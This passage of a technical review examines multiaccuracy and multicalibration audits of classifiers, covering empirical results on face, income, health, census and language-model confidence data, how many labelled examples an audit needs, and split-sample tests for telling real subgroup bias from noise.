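Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder gave the best results, but also that the method may work with any sufficiently expressive features. The second conclusion fits the numbers better. The published version of their paper leaves out this comparison and the LFW+a study.

The photographs with the highest auditor scores give more direct evidence about what the auditor found. In the second round, the faces at the top were all dark-skinned women. Three faces picked at random from the test set would all be dark-skinned women only about 1% of the time, so this probably isn't a coincidence. But these are only a few photographs, and the people who described them already knew which group had the most errors. Since PPB has labels for gender and skin type, a better check would compare the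 auditor's average score across the four groups on all 415 test faces.

### Income and health records

The other two studies used decision trees of depth 5 and drew their audit samples from the same population as the training data, so the correction didn't have to adapt to a new population.

The income study used Adult, a standard data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on 27,145 people, audited it on 3,017 and tested it on 15,060. They removed race and gender from the data, but Adult also records family roles such as husband and wife, which reveal many people's gender.

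The health study used records of 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a British research database, with 60 traits for each person. Kim and colleagues invented a disease and generated its labels from the traits, using a different formula for each of four groups defined by age and gender. The formula was linear for older women and more complicated for the other groups. They trained a network on 32,000 people and audited it on 4,000, leaving age and gender out of the data for both steps.

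As a comparison, they used the audit sample to train a separate network for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Data | Group | Share | Original | Corrected | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Everyone | 100 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| Adult | White men | 62.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| Adult | White women | 27.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
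| Adult | Black men | 4.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Adult | Black women | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Biobank | Everyone | 100 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| Biobank | Older women | 15.0 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Biobank | Older men | 19.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Biobank | Younger women | 24.6 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| Biobank | Younger men | 40.7 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 11.3 |

The 2018 paper also swaps the shares of black and white people in the Adult dataset, but the published version by Kim and colleagues correctly lists them as 9.7% black and 90.3% white.

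Every group improved in both studies, so there was no trade-off like the one on LFW+a. In the Adult study, white men were the largest group and had the highest error rate, and they accounted for more than four fifths of the improvement. For black women, the classifier made about two fewer mistakes among some 720 people. The Adult study therefore isn't evidence that auditing helps minorities in particular.

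The Biobank result is closer to what the method is meant to do. Older women were 15% of the population and received about half of the total improvement, although the auditor wasn't given anyone's age or gender. Kim and colleagues had created the difference between the groups themselves, so they could have tested directly whether the audit found the right group by checking whether the worst leaves of the first tree contained mostly older women. They report only error rates, which would also have fallen if the trees had found several overlapping groups that each included some older women.

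The separate networks were a weak comparison. The one for black women was trained on only about 145 examples. The one for older women had about 600 and was still wrong 37.6% of the time, even though the labels in this group followed a linear formula. A stronger comparison would be a single set of boosted trees trained from scratch on the audit sample, since the correction is close to gradient boosting. If those trees had done as well as the corrected classifier on Adult, a weak original network would explain the improvement better than the audit would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poorly trained initial classifiers may explain some of their results, but doubt that they explain all of them.

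### Kernel audits of census data

Long and colleagues tested their kernel audit on more data sets and against other methods. They used US Census records for four prediction tasks: income, public health insurance, employment and whether someone had changed address. For each task they chose two states, not always the same two. They trained four kinds of classifier (logistic regression, random forests, naive Bayes and a small neural network) and ran each experiment five times.

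The competing methods were MCBoost, which implements Kim and colleagues' approach, and LSBoost, which repeatedly fits a regression within each score level to improve calibration. Long and colleagues measured the kernel audit value, the calibration error, and how well the scores rank people with label 1 above people with label 0.

The one-step correction achieved the lowest kernel audit values without worsening the ranking. MCBoost also reduced these values effectively but barely improved calibration. LSBoost improved calibration but worsened both the kernel audit value and the ranking. The neural networks needed little correction.

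The comparison favours the kernel method because that method is designed to reduce the kernel audit value, while MCBoost and LSBoost search for other kinds of test functions. Long and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also leave open how their witness function relates to demographic groups, so the benchmark shows that the errors became harder for a kernel to detect without showing which groups they affected.

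They get their best overall results by adding *isotonic regression*, a standard method that replaces each score with the observed frequency of label 1 at similar scores while preserving the order of the scores. It doesn't use groups. On its own, it brought the calibration error below 0.02 in all 40 benchmarks, while LSBoost did so in only 23. They also write that isotonic regression alone had a "significantly lower" kernel audit value than their method in 20 of the 40, but they probably meant "higher", since they take this as support for their method.

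The correlation of 0.828 between the witness function and the classifier's errors comes from the synthetic crescents described earlier, not from the census data. On the crescents, a straight-line classifier fails in one compact region, which a kernel can learn easily. The result confirms that the method can locate errors of this kind. High income is much harder to predict from census records, so even a perfect audit would correlate less with individual errors in that data.

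### When is a correction worth making?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) made the largest independent comparison in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image data sets. For each data set, they chose 10 to 20 groups in advance, such as black women or married people over 60. Their study therefore tests how well the algorithms correct errors in known groups, but doesn't test whether an auditor can discover unknown groups.

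They measured the calibration error in whichever group had the largest, which is roughly the average gap between scores and actual frequencies. These are some of their results, using the better of two multicalibration algorithms:

| Data | Classifier | Original | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey | Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
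| Online comments | DistilBERT (a language model) | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews | ResNet-56 (a deep network) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Hansen and colleagues found that multicalibration gave no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training for small neural networks on tabular data. Poorly calibrated classifiers, such as naive Bayes, improved a lot, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much. On images and text, one multicalibration algorithm improved results for the worst group in five of six cases. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six and did better than multicalibration on the online comments.

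Some of the large improvements may not come from correcting the classifier. On the medical survey, one algorithm's best version had exactly the same results for six different classifiers. The algorithm probably learned the task from scratch, because this version used all the training data for the correction and left none for the classifier.

This is an extreme case of a trade-off that developers face, though outside auditors don't. Labelled examples used for correction can't also be used to train the classifier. On mortgage data, the version with the lowest worst-group error set aside 40% of the training data and lost about two points of accuracy.

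*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) also found little to correct in models that predict income and health insurance from census data. Its logistic regressions, decision trees and random forests were already multiaccurate for the chosen groups, so adjusting them for multiaccuracy brought no benefit, though adjusting for multicalibration did help the decision trees.

This seems to conflict with Long and colleagues, who found non-negligible audit values for most classifiers on the same kind of data. But the two studies used different classes of tests, and a classifier can be right on average for every named group while an audit with a flexible kernel still finds errors elsewhere. If that explains the difference, the main reason to audit ordinary tabular classifiers is to find errors in groups that nobody has named, which these large comparisons don't cover.

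The results also make the Adult study look less typical. Correction cut a neural network's error rate by almost a quarter in that study, whereas Hansen and colleagues found almost no gain for such networks on tabular data. The results aren't directly comparable, because Hansen and colleagues measured calibration rather than wrong decisions, but the difference is consistent with the suspicion that the original Adult network was poorly trained.

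### Confidence scores of language models

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies these corrections to language models' confidence in their answers. It tests four models, all small by current standards, on six sets of questions. It forms groups by clustering similar questions or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one.

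One of their methods, a multiaccuracy correction, fits a logistic regression to the original score and the group indicators, which makes the average residual in every group zero on the fitting sample. They compared it with plain rescaling, which ignores the groups. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the average squared residual fell from 0.305 to 0.228 with rescaling and to 0.224 with the multiaccuracy correction. On each of the six sets, rescaling alone achieved about 95% or more of the reduction.

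Using groups also made little difference within subjects. Detommaso and colleagues measured the squared calibration error in 16 subject areas of MMLU, and the multiaccuracy correction and plain rescaling never differed by more than 0.0004. Their own multicalibration algorithm did better in most subjects. It corrects larger groups of answers at a time than the standard version and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. The standard version overfitted and had a higher average squared residual than plain rescaling on all six sets.

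The choice of groups may explain why there was so little to gain. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied the model Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They started with scores that were already corrected by topic. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70–80%, the scores looked fine, with an average confidence of 76.1% and 74.7% correct. But they found two opposite errors when they separated the answers by whether the reasoning had considered several plausible answers:

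| Reasoning considered several answers | Average confidence | Correct | Average signed residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75.6% | 50.0% | +0.256 |
| No | 76.4% | 90.6% | −0.142 |

The auditor can't find these errors using the topic and the score, because the errors cancel out within this combination of the two. Splitting the scores at 1/2 wouldn't help, since they all fall on the same side. The auditor needs a feature that describes the reasoning.

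Fedorova and colleagues got such features by having a language model answer questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Across four sets of questions, adding groups based on the answers to the existing topics reduced the average squared residual on held-out data by 4.5% to 15.0%. People chose the questions, so this doesn't test automatic discovery, but it shows that the right features can expose errors that remain after correcting by topic.

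They also tried using only the reasoning groups, without topics. This improved calibration within topics, including the worst one, substantially more than ordinary calibration did. As in the Biobank study, the correction helped groups it had no labels for. This was possible because the errors depended more on how the model had reasoned than on the subject of the question.

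## How many labelled examples does an audit need?

The number of labelled examples an audit needs depends mostly on how large the group is, how large its bias is, and how many groups the auditor searches. For a group that makes up 2% of the population and whose scores are too high by 0.1 on average, about 7,200 labelled examples are enough if the auditor has named the group in advance, and about 22,000 if the auditor has to find it among a million candidates.

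### One group named in advance

The standard deviation of the residuals within the group, σ, measures how far they typically lie from their average. If everyone in the group has a score of 0.2 or 0.8 and the scores are about right, σ = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The average residual of m members then has a standard error of 0.4/√m, which is the typical gap between the sample average and the true bias.

A common rule of thumb counts a result as a finding if it is at least three standard errors from zero. A bias of 0.1 equals three standard errors when

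0.1 = 3 × 0.4/√m, so √m = 12 and m = 144.

Only one example in fifty belongs to the group, so a random sample has to contain 144/0.02 = 7,200 examples. Doubling the bias would reduce the required number to a quarter, and halving the group's share would double it.

At exactly this size, the audit succeeds half the time, because the sample average is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it. For an 80% chance of success, the auditor needs 236 members and therefore 11,800 examples.

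These figures are for examples drawn at random. If the auditor can identify the group's members in unlabelled records, for example with a leaf rule, only those 144 need labels.

### Searching a million groups

The more groups an auditor searches, the more will appear biased by chance. If none of a million groups were biased, about 1,350 would still have an estimated bias more than three standard errors above zero. The auditor could not tell a real bias at that level from these chance results.

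A million tests is a realistic number. The twenty yes-or-no facts from the earlier example define 496,128 groups with exactly five conditions, and checking each group for scores that are too high and for scores that are too low takes 992,256 tests.

For N tests, noise alone rarely exceeds √(2 ln N) standard errors, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the numbers in the table below, the chance that any test exceeds this threshold is at most about 10%. Setting the bias equal to that many standard errors gives

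n = 2σ² ln N / (γ · b²),

where γ is the subgroup share and b the bias. With γ = 0.02, b = 0.1 and σ = 0.4:

| Tests searched | Threshold in standard errors | Group members | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 221 | 11,100 |
| 77,520 | 4.7 | 360 | 18,000 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 442 | 22,100 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 663 | 33,200 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 3,700 examples, while halving the bias to be detected quadruples the total. These figures again give even odds of success, and an 80% chance with a million tests takes about 30,000 examples. The figures also assume that sample averages are normally distributed, which is a little optimistic this far into the tails. Bernstein's inequality, a bound that avoids this assumption, adds about a fifth to the number of examples needed.

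### Why the general bound gives millions

Textbook theory reaches a much larger number. It asks for *uniform convergence*, meaning that the sample value of every test in the class is close to its population value at the same time. Kim and colleagues state that the number of examples this takes is proportional to

(dimension + ln(1/δ)) / α²,

where δ (delta) is the acceptable chance of failure and the dimension measures the size of the class. For a finite class the dimension is at most the logarithm of the number of tests.

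In our example, the group's audit value is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so α has to be about that small. The dimension is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, and a 5% chance of failure adds 3.0. Dividing the total, 16.8, by 0.002² gives 4.2 million examples, before any constant factor.

The gap comes from the variance of the product of test and residual. The general bound allows this product to range from −1 to 1, so its variance could be as large as 1. But the indicator of a 2% group is zero for 98% of the examples, and its product with the residual has a variance of only γσ² = 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032. Multiplying the 4.2 million by twice this variance, as in the normal approximation, gives about 27,000, which is the earlier 22,000 plus an allowance for δ.

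So the general bound grows with 1/γ² when the group shrinks, while the true requirement grows with 1/γ. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, prove the better dependence for calibration errors within groups. To measure the bias to within ε in every sufficiently large group and at every sufficiently common score level, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

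ln(number of groups and score levels) / (ε² · γ · ψ),

where ψ (psi) is the smallest share of a group's members that a score level may have and still count. This is for a single given classifier, and they also cover whole classes of them. Their lower bound has the same 1/(ε²γψ), so the dependence on group size can't be improved.

The factor ψ accounts for the extra examples needed when a group is split by score. If the members of our 2% group are spread evenly over ten score levels, finding a bias of 0.1 at one particular level takes 72,000 examples instead of 7,200.

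Kim and colleagues describe their bound as generic and say they made no effort to optimize it. It's useful for seeing how the number of labelled examples needed grows with the class, but an auditor who used it to plan a labelling budget would probably give up on small groups they could audit.

### How large an audit value noise can produce

The same arithmetic shows how much apparent bias an auditor would find by chance in a classifier with no bias in any subgroup. Suppose the auditor divides 3,017 examples, the size of Kim and colleagues' audit sample for the Adult income data, into 32 equal leaves that were fixed in advance. Each leaf has about 94 examples, so its average residual has a standard error of 0.4/√94 = 0.041. The leaves' average residuals would differ from zero by an average of 0.8 standard errors, or 0.033.

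If the test function is +1 on leaves with a positive average and −1 on the others, every leaf's deviation contributes positively. The audit value on the fitting sample is therefore about 0.033, although the population value is zero. A perfect classifier would fail an audit with a tolerance of 0.01 by a wide margin. Reducing the noise to 0.01 would take about 33,000 examples.

Similar formulas hold for other auditors. In this table K is the number of leaves, d the number of features, and the last column uses 3,017 examples:

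| Test function fitted to pure noise | Typical audit value on the fitting sample | With σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of K fixed leaves, K = 32 | σ · √(2K/(πn)) | 0.033 |
| Linear fit, d = 32, scaled to an average square of 1 | σ · √(d/n) | 0.041 |
| Kernel witness function with norm 1 | σ / √n | 0.007 |

Scaling the function to stay between −1 and 1 lowers the linear figure to about 0.011, because the largest of 3,017 fitted values is typically 3.7 times their root mean square. Without any scaling, the audit value of an unpenalized linear fit is σ²d/n, or 0.0017 here. That is 17 times the default tolerance of the R package mcboost, whose default auditor evaluates its fit on the same sample used for fitting.

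A real tree does worse than the table suggests, because it uses the residuals to choose its leaves. When the residuals are pure noise and there are twenty unrelated yes-or-no features, the best first split typically gains about 4.5 times as much as a split fixed in advance. Evaluating the function on held-out data removes this inflation for any auditor.

### What a few hundred faces can show

Labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure the result of a correction. In the PPB study, the correction cut the error rate on the 88 or so dark-skinned women in the test set from 39.8% to 12.5%. The standard error of the corrected rate is

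√(0.125 × 0.875 / 88) = 0.035,

so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 19%. The original rate has a standard error of 5.2 points. The improvement of 27 points is still more than four standard errors, even if we treat the two rates as independent, so it is almost certainly real.

The smaller differences are less certain. Retraining the network gave an error rate of 6.8% on the same women, 5.7 points lower than the correction, but that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. On the other face collection, LFW+a, the correction had an error rate of 8.2% on black women, compared with 11.6% for retraining. That test set has fewer than 150 black women, so the difference is about one standard error. Since both methods were tested on the same faces, the exact uncertainty depends on how often they made the same mistakes, which can't be worked out from the published error rates.

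Kim and colleagues' audit sample of 855 faces was large enough for its main task. Nearly all the mistakes on women went in the same direction, so if we treat decisions as scores, the bias for dark-skinned women was about 0.4 in size. A bias that large reaches three standard errors with only 14 dark-skinned women, or 65 randomly chosen faces, and even a search over a million tests would need roughly 200 faces. Small audit samples work well for large errors that affect a fifth of the population, but 855 examples would contain only 17 members of our 2% group.

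Kim and colleagues conclude that the correction is more data-efficient than retraining, because it did better relative to retraining when the audit sample was smaller. That is plausible, since retraining changes all the weights in two layers of a network, while the correction adds a few simple functions. But the relative comparison doesn't show how small a sample can get before the correction stops helping. With 415 test faces, differences of one or two percentage points in overall accuracy could also be due to chance.

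### Why repeated rounds need fresh data

So far the auditor has used its sample once, but correcting a classifier takes several rounds. Reusing the same examples in each round causes a problem that more careful testing within a round doesn't solve.

In the earlier example of a classifier with no bias and 32 fixed leaves, if the auditor subtracts each leaf's average residual from the scores, the sample audit value falls from 0.033 to exactly zero. But those averages were only noise, so subtracting them introduces real biases of the same size. The population audit value rises from zero to about 0.033, and the auditor can't detect this with the same sample. Every later round on the same data can add more noise. With a fresh sample, the auditor would see the new biases as ordinary errors and could correct them in the next round.

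In Kim and colleagues' theory, each round therefore uses its own sample, so the total is the number of rounds times the sample size per round. Both grow in proportion to 1/α², so the total grows in proportion to 1/α⁴. For a tolerance α of 0.05, an initial loss of 0.3 and a million tests, one round takes about 6,700 examples, again ignoring constant factors. The convergence proof allows up to 1,920 rounds, for a total of up to about 13 million examples.

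A small audit sample can't practically be split into a separate batch for each round. Dividing 3,017 people among the 50 rounds of the Adult study would leave about 60 per round, or about two per leaf of a full tree of depth 5. When the sample is small, Kim and colleagues suggest putting all the examples in one batch and adding noise to limit overfitting.

Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, show how this works in a related problem, where the aim is to predict nearly as well in every group as the best simple model for that group. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a group on which some simple model beats the current predictor:

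1. It multiplies the group's share of the sample by the difference in average loss.
2. It adds a random number to this product and compares the result with a threshold, which also contains a random number.
3. If the result exceeds the threshold, it replaces the predictions for that group and draws a new threshold. Otherwise it moves on to the next combination of group and model.

The random numbers are large enough to hide the effect of any single example on the algorithm's decisions. This property, *differential privacy*, was developed to protect personal data, but it also prevents overfitting. If no single example can change the decisions much, they can't depend on the peculiarities of the sample. The number of labelled examples needed depends mainly on how many updates the algorithm makes rather than how many comparisons it makes, so it can search many groups without needing many more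 examples.

The noise improves the error bound. The earlier algorithm's bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples, and the new one shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about 5.7 times as many examples instead of 8. The new bound for each group also depends on that group's share of the sample rather than the smallest group's.

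### The best known rates

Newer algorithms need fewer examples than Kim and colleagues' 1/α⁴, so that figure is no longer a theoretical requirement. In 2026, several papers established how many examples are needed to learn a predictor with each of the properties discussed so far. Their results are *minimax* rates, meaning that some algorithm needs no more than this many examples on any population, and no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer on the hardest populations.

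For multiaccuracy, the number of labelled examples needed scales as ln N/α², where N is the number of tests and α is the tolerance. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that this many examples are enough for any finite collection of tests, up to logarithmic factors, even if the tests depend on the predicted score as well as the input. For a million tests and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 5,500 examples, ignoring constant factors, compared with 13 million under the earlier theory.

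Calibration takes more data because it adds tests. Suppose a predictor uses k different scores. Its calibration error is the sum, over these scores, of the share of examples with that score times the absolute bias. A test with the right sign for each score measures the whole sum. There are 2^k ways to assign the signs, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to k. The requirement therefore becomes (ln N + k)/α², so it depends on how few scores the predictor can use.

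*Multicalibration* needs about 1/α scores, since a coarser grid could introduce errors larger than α. This gives ln N/α² + 1/α³ examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the 1/α³ term is unavoidable, even for a simple population with one feature, if the number of groups grows slightly as α shrinks. If the number of groups stays fixed, 1/α² is enough, because the learner can predict the average label for each combination of group memberships. With three groups, for example, there are at most eight combinations.

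*Calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population, falls between the two. Lu and colleagues determined its rate in November 2026. Their algorithm rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest grid values, with probabilities that leave the average unchanged. They space the grid so that the errors from neighbouring intervals nearly cancel. With k scores, the remaining error is about 1/k² instead of 1/k, so k only has to be about 1/√α, and the extra term falls to 1/α^2.5.

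But with random scores, two people with identical records can be treated differently, which a bank would struggle to defend. Lu and colleagues prove that calibrated multiaccuracy requires more data if each input must always get the same score. Noarov and Roth had shown that this restriction requires no extra data for multicalibration.

| Property to be learned | Examples, up to constants and logarithms | With α = 0.01 and a million tests |
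|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | ln N/α² | 140,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | ln N/α² + 1/α^(5/2) | 240,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ln N/α² + (ln N)^(1/3)/α^(8/3) | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | ln N/α² + 1/α³ | 1,140,000 |

The last column is useful only for comparing the rows, because the theorems leave out constants and logarithmic factors that could change every entry. The rates also measure errors as averages over the whole population and don't account for the small variance of a small group's test. For our 2% group with a bias of 0.1, α would have to be 0.002, and the multiaccuracy rate alone would come to 3.5 million labelled examples.

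A learner needs more examples if it can't go through all the tests one by one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies learners that can access the tests only through a search procedure, which takes weighted examples and returns the test that fits them best. Ridge regression and decision trees play a similar role in an audit. The class of tests may be infinite here, and its *VC dimension* D, the largest number of inputs that its tests can label in every possible way, replaces ln N. These learners need about D/α³ examples for multicalibration, compared with about D/α² + 1/α³ for learners without the restriction. Okoroafor proves that they can't avoid needing the extra examples when D is at least about 1/α, unless they call the procedure an enormous number of times.

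### Measuring a classifier that already exists

All of these rates are for learning a new predictor, but an outside auditor usually wants to know how far a given classifier is from the requirement. A learner can choose a predictor that is easy to get right, while an auditor has to evaluate whatever scores the vendor chose. For example, a learner who only needs calibration can estimate the average label from about 1/α² examples and give everyone that score.

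For multiaccuracy, the difference hardly matters. Uniform convergence over the tests is enough to measure the largest audit value, so both tasks take about ln N/α² examples. For multicalibration, Okoroafor shows that measuring the error of a classifier with k different scores takes at most about (D + k)/α² examples. If the classifier returns only decisions, k is 2 and splitting by score adds almost no examples. With a thousand different scores, the guarantee requires about 1000/α² examples. The auditor can reduce this number by merging nearby scores, but opposite errors within a merged level then cancel. These bounds cover only the number of examples, and computing the multicalibration error from them can be much harder.

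Long and colleagues report that the gap between their kernel audit's estimated value and the population value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many features each input has. This rate looks better than the results for trees and linear functions partly because the kernel's class contains only functions of limited norm. If the members of a group are all alike and unlike everyone else, the group contributes its share times its bias to the kernel audit value. For our 2% group, that contribution is 0.002. Noise alone gives 0.4/√n on the fitting sample, so it takes 40,000 examples to reduce the noise to 0.002. Long and colleagues reduce the risk of mistaking noise for a finding by learning the witness function on one sample and evaluating it on another.

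### Choosing which cases to label

Random sampling wastes most labels on people outside the affected group. Several papers from 2026 show how an auditor who can choose whom to label can avoid this waste without invalidating the audit's result.

Auditors like to look at results as they come in, try another group if nothing turns up, and stop once they find something. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because if the auditor checks it after every case, it will eventually signal a failure even when there is none.

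*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a series of bets. Suppose a bank's classifier gives a group of applicants a score of 0.8, and the auditor suspects that only 70% of them repay. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and labels one applicant at a time, multiplying the money by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 if the applicant repaid and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 if not. If 80% actually repay, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, regardless of when the auditor stops or which group they choose each applicant from, as long as they make each choice before seeing the next label.

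If the suspicion is correct, the money grows by about 2.9% per label on average, and the auditor reaches 20 units after about 106 labels. If only half of the applicants repay and the auditor bets accordingly, the auditor needs about 13 labels. These numbers don't depend on the group's share of the population, because the auditor draws cases directly from the group. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 labelled cases.

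Such small numbers are enough only for finding a failure. Concluding that there is none requires assuming that the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group, and Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak. Their method also tests whether a group's average performance is below a fixed target. If performance is measured by accuracy, a group whose outcomes are merely hard to predict would also fail, unless the target is the accuracy the scores imply, as in the bank example.

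*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) covers the case where the groups are known and the auditor can label only a fraction of the records. Its method uses a model's predictions to decide which records are most informative to label, for one group or several at once, and uses the predictions in place of labels for the rest.

Suppose half of a group has a score of 0.5 and the other half has 0.99. If the scores are right, the residuals have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. An auditor who labels the two halves in proportion to these numbers, and weights the results to compensate, needs 31% fewer labels than with random labelling to estimate the group's bias equally precisely. But only a sixth of the labels then go to the confident half. If the classifier is confidently wrong there, which is the kind of error an audit should catch, the estimate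 will be noisier than the auditor expects. A minimum labelling rate for every score level would limit this risk.

The auditor in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) needs even fewer queries, but it measures a different quantity, the difference in a classifier's average output between known groups. Measuring this requires no labels. The number of queries grows at most with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, instead of the 1/ε² needed for direct estimation. This is possible because the auditor knows what kind of model it is auditing and, if the owner is honest, the answers contain no noise, so each one can permanently rule out some candidate models. A residual audit compares scores with outcomes that are partly random, so a single label rules out very little and the number of labels needed grows with 1/ε² again.

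## How can an auditor tell a real subgroup from noise?

An auditor can tell a real subgroup from noise by learning the test function on one half of the audit sample and measuring its audit value on the other half. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, call this strategy "hunt and test" and trace it to statistical work from the 1970s. The method for learning the function can be as complicated as the auditor likes, because the evidence comes only from the second half.

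### The split-sample test

The test has four steps.

1. Split the audit sample at random and train the auditor on the first half. It returns h.
2. For each of the n examples in the second half, multiply h(x) by the residual f(x) − y.
3. Divide the average of these products by its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √n. Call the result T.
4. Compare T with a standard normal distribution. If the population audit value of h is zero, T exceeds 1.645 only about 5% of the time.

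Suppose a bank audits its classifier on 2,000 applicants. The auditor grows a tree on the first 1,000, and its worst leaf contains self-employed applicants who have been customers for under two years. Their scores are too low by 0.20 on average. The auditor sets h to −1 in this leaf and 0 elsewhere. Of the other 1,000 applicants, 100 fall in this leaf. Their scores are too low by 0.12 on average, and their residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4.

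| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit value | 0.1 × 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Standard deviation of the products | √(0.1 × (0.4² + 0.12²) − 0.012²) | 0.132 |
| Standard error | 0.132 / √1000 | 0.0042 |
| T | 0.012 / 0.0042 | 2.9 |
| p-value | chance that a standard normal variable exceeds T | 0.002 |
| 95% lower confidence bound | 0.012 − 1.645 × 0.0042 | 0.005 |

If the true audit value of h were zero, a result this large would occur in about one audit in 500. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true value is at least 0.005, which for a subgroup that is a tenth of the population means scores at least 0.05 too low on average. The estimated bias fell from 0.20 to 0.12 between the halves, which is normal because the tree chose this leaf partly for residuals that were large by chance.

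T is approximately normal because the second half was not used to choose h. For those 1,000 applicants, h is a fixed function, and the products are independent draws from one distribution. If the classifier has no bias, the residual averages zero at every x, so the products average zero too. By the central limit theorem, their average is approximately normal. This argument fails on the first half because h depends on the residuals it multiplies. The approximation is also poor when h is nonzero for only a few test examples.

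*A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to test whether two samples come from different distributions. The test looks only for large positive values of T, because the first half of the data has already determined the sign of h. The paper also derives the chance of detecting a real difference, which depends on the average product divided by the standard deviation of the products. In the bank's case this ratio is 0.091, and a true audit value of 0.012 would produce a significant result 89% of the time.

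Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing h to maximise this ratio. For a subgroup's indicator, the ratio is roughly b√γ/σ when the bias b is small, where γ is the subgroup's share and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The function with the largest audit value is not always the easiest to confirm, because a group four times as large as another, with a quarter of the bias, has the same audit value but half the ratio.

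### Zero or a tolerance

With enough data, almost any classifier fails a test against zero. If the bank had a million test examples, the standard error would be about 0.00013, and a bias of 0.004 in the same leaf, too small to justify changing a lending policy, would be three standard errors from zero.

To test against a tolerance, the auditor subtracts it from the audit value before dividing by the standard error. This is equivalent to checking whether the lower confidence bound exceeds the tolerance. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) uses this comparison for a different measure of unfairness. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bank's T is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.32. The auditor has good evidence that the scores in the leaf are too low, but not that the classifier exceeds this tolerance.

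### Residuals from a fitted model

Statisticians developed similar tests to check whether a regression model leaves out something important. Shah and Bühlmann (2017), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for high dimensional linear models*, fit a linear model, then try to predict its residuals with a more flexible method, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees). If the linear model is right, its residuals should be little more than noise. If the flexible method predicts them better than it could predict noise, the linear model has missed a curve or an interaction.

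Fitting a model makes its residuals on the same data depend on one another, so they don't behave like independent noise even when the model is correct. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, Shah and Bühlmann solve this by simulation. Once the residuals are scaled to a fixed length, their distribution doesn't depend on the true coefficients or the noise level. An auditor can therefore generate pure noise, fit the linear model to it, run the flexible method on the resulting scaled residuals, and repeat. The p-value is the proportion of runs in which the simulated residuals are at least as predictable as the real ones. The auditor doesn't need to split the sample, because the flexible method overfits the simulated residuals just as much as the real ones.

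When there are more features than examples, Shah and Bühlmann use the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The distribution of its residuals depends on the unknown coefficients, so they approximate it by simulating from the fitted model. Their proof that this works requires strong conditions, but the approximation was often accurate in their experiments even when those conditions were unlikely to hold.

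Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, extend the idea to models such as logistic regression, where no similar simulation result is available. They split the sample, learn the residual predictor h on one half, and correlate its predictions with the residuals on the other. They fit a separate model to each half, and errors in its coefficients shift all the residuals slightly. These shifts can add up to a substantial shift in T. They therefore remove from h nearly everything that a weighted sum of the model's features could reproduce. Errors in the coefficients then barely affect T, which is approximately normal again.

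The simulations used 800 observations and 500 features, with half of the sample used for learning. At the 5% level, the test rejected correct logistic models in 2% to 6% of runs. When the model lacked a strong interaction between two features, the test rejected it in 86% to 100% of runs.

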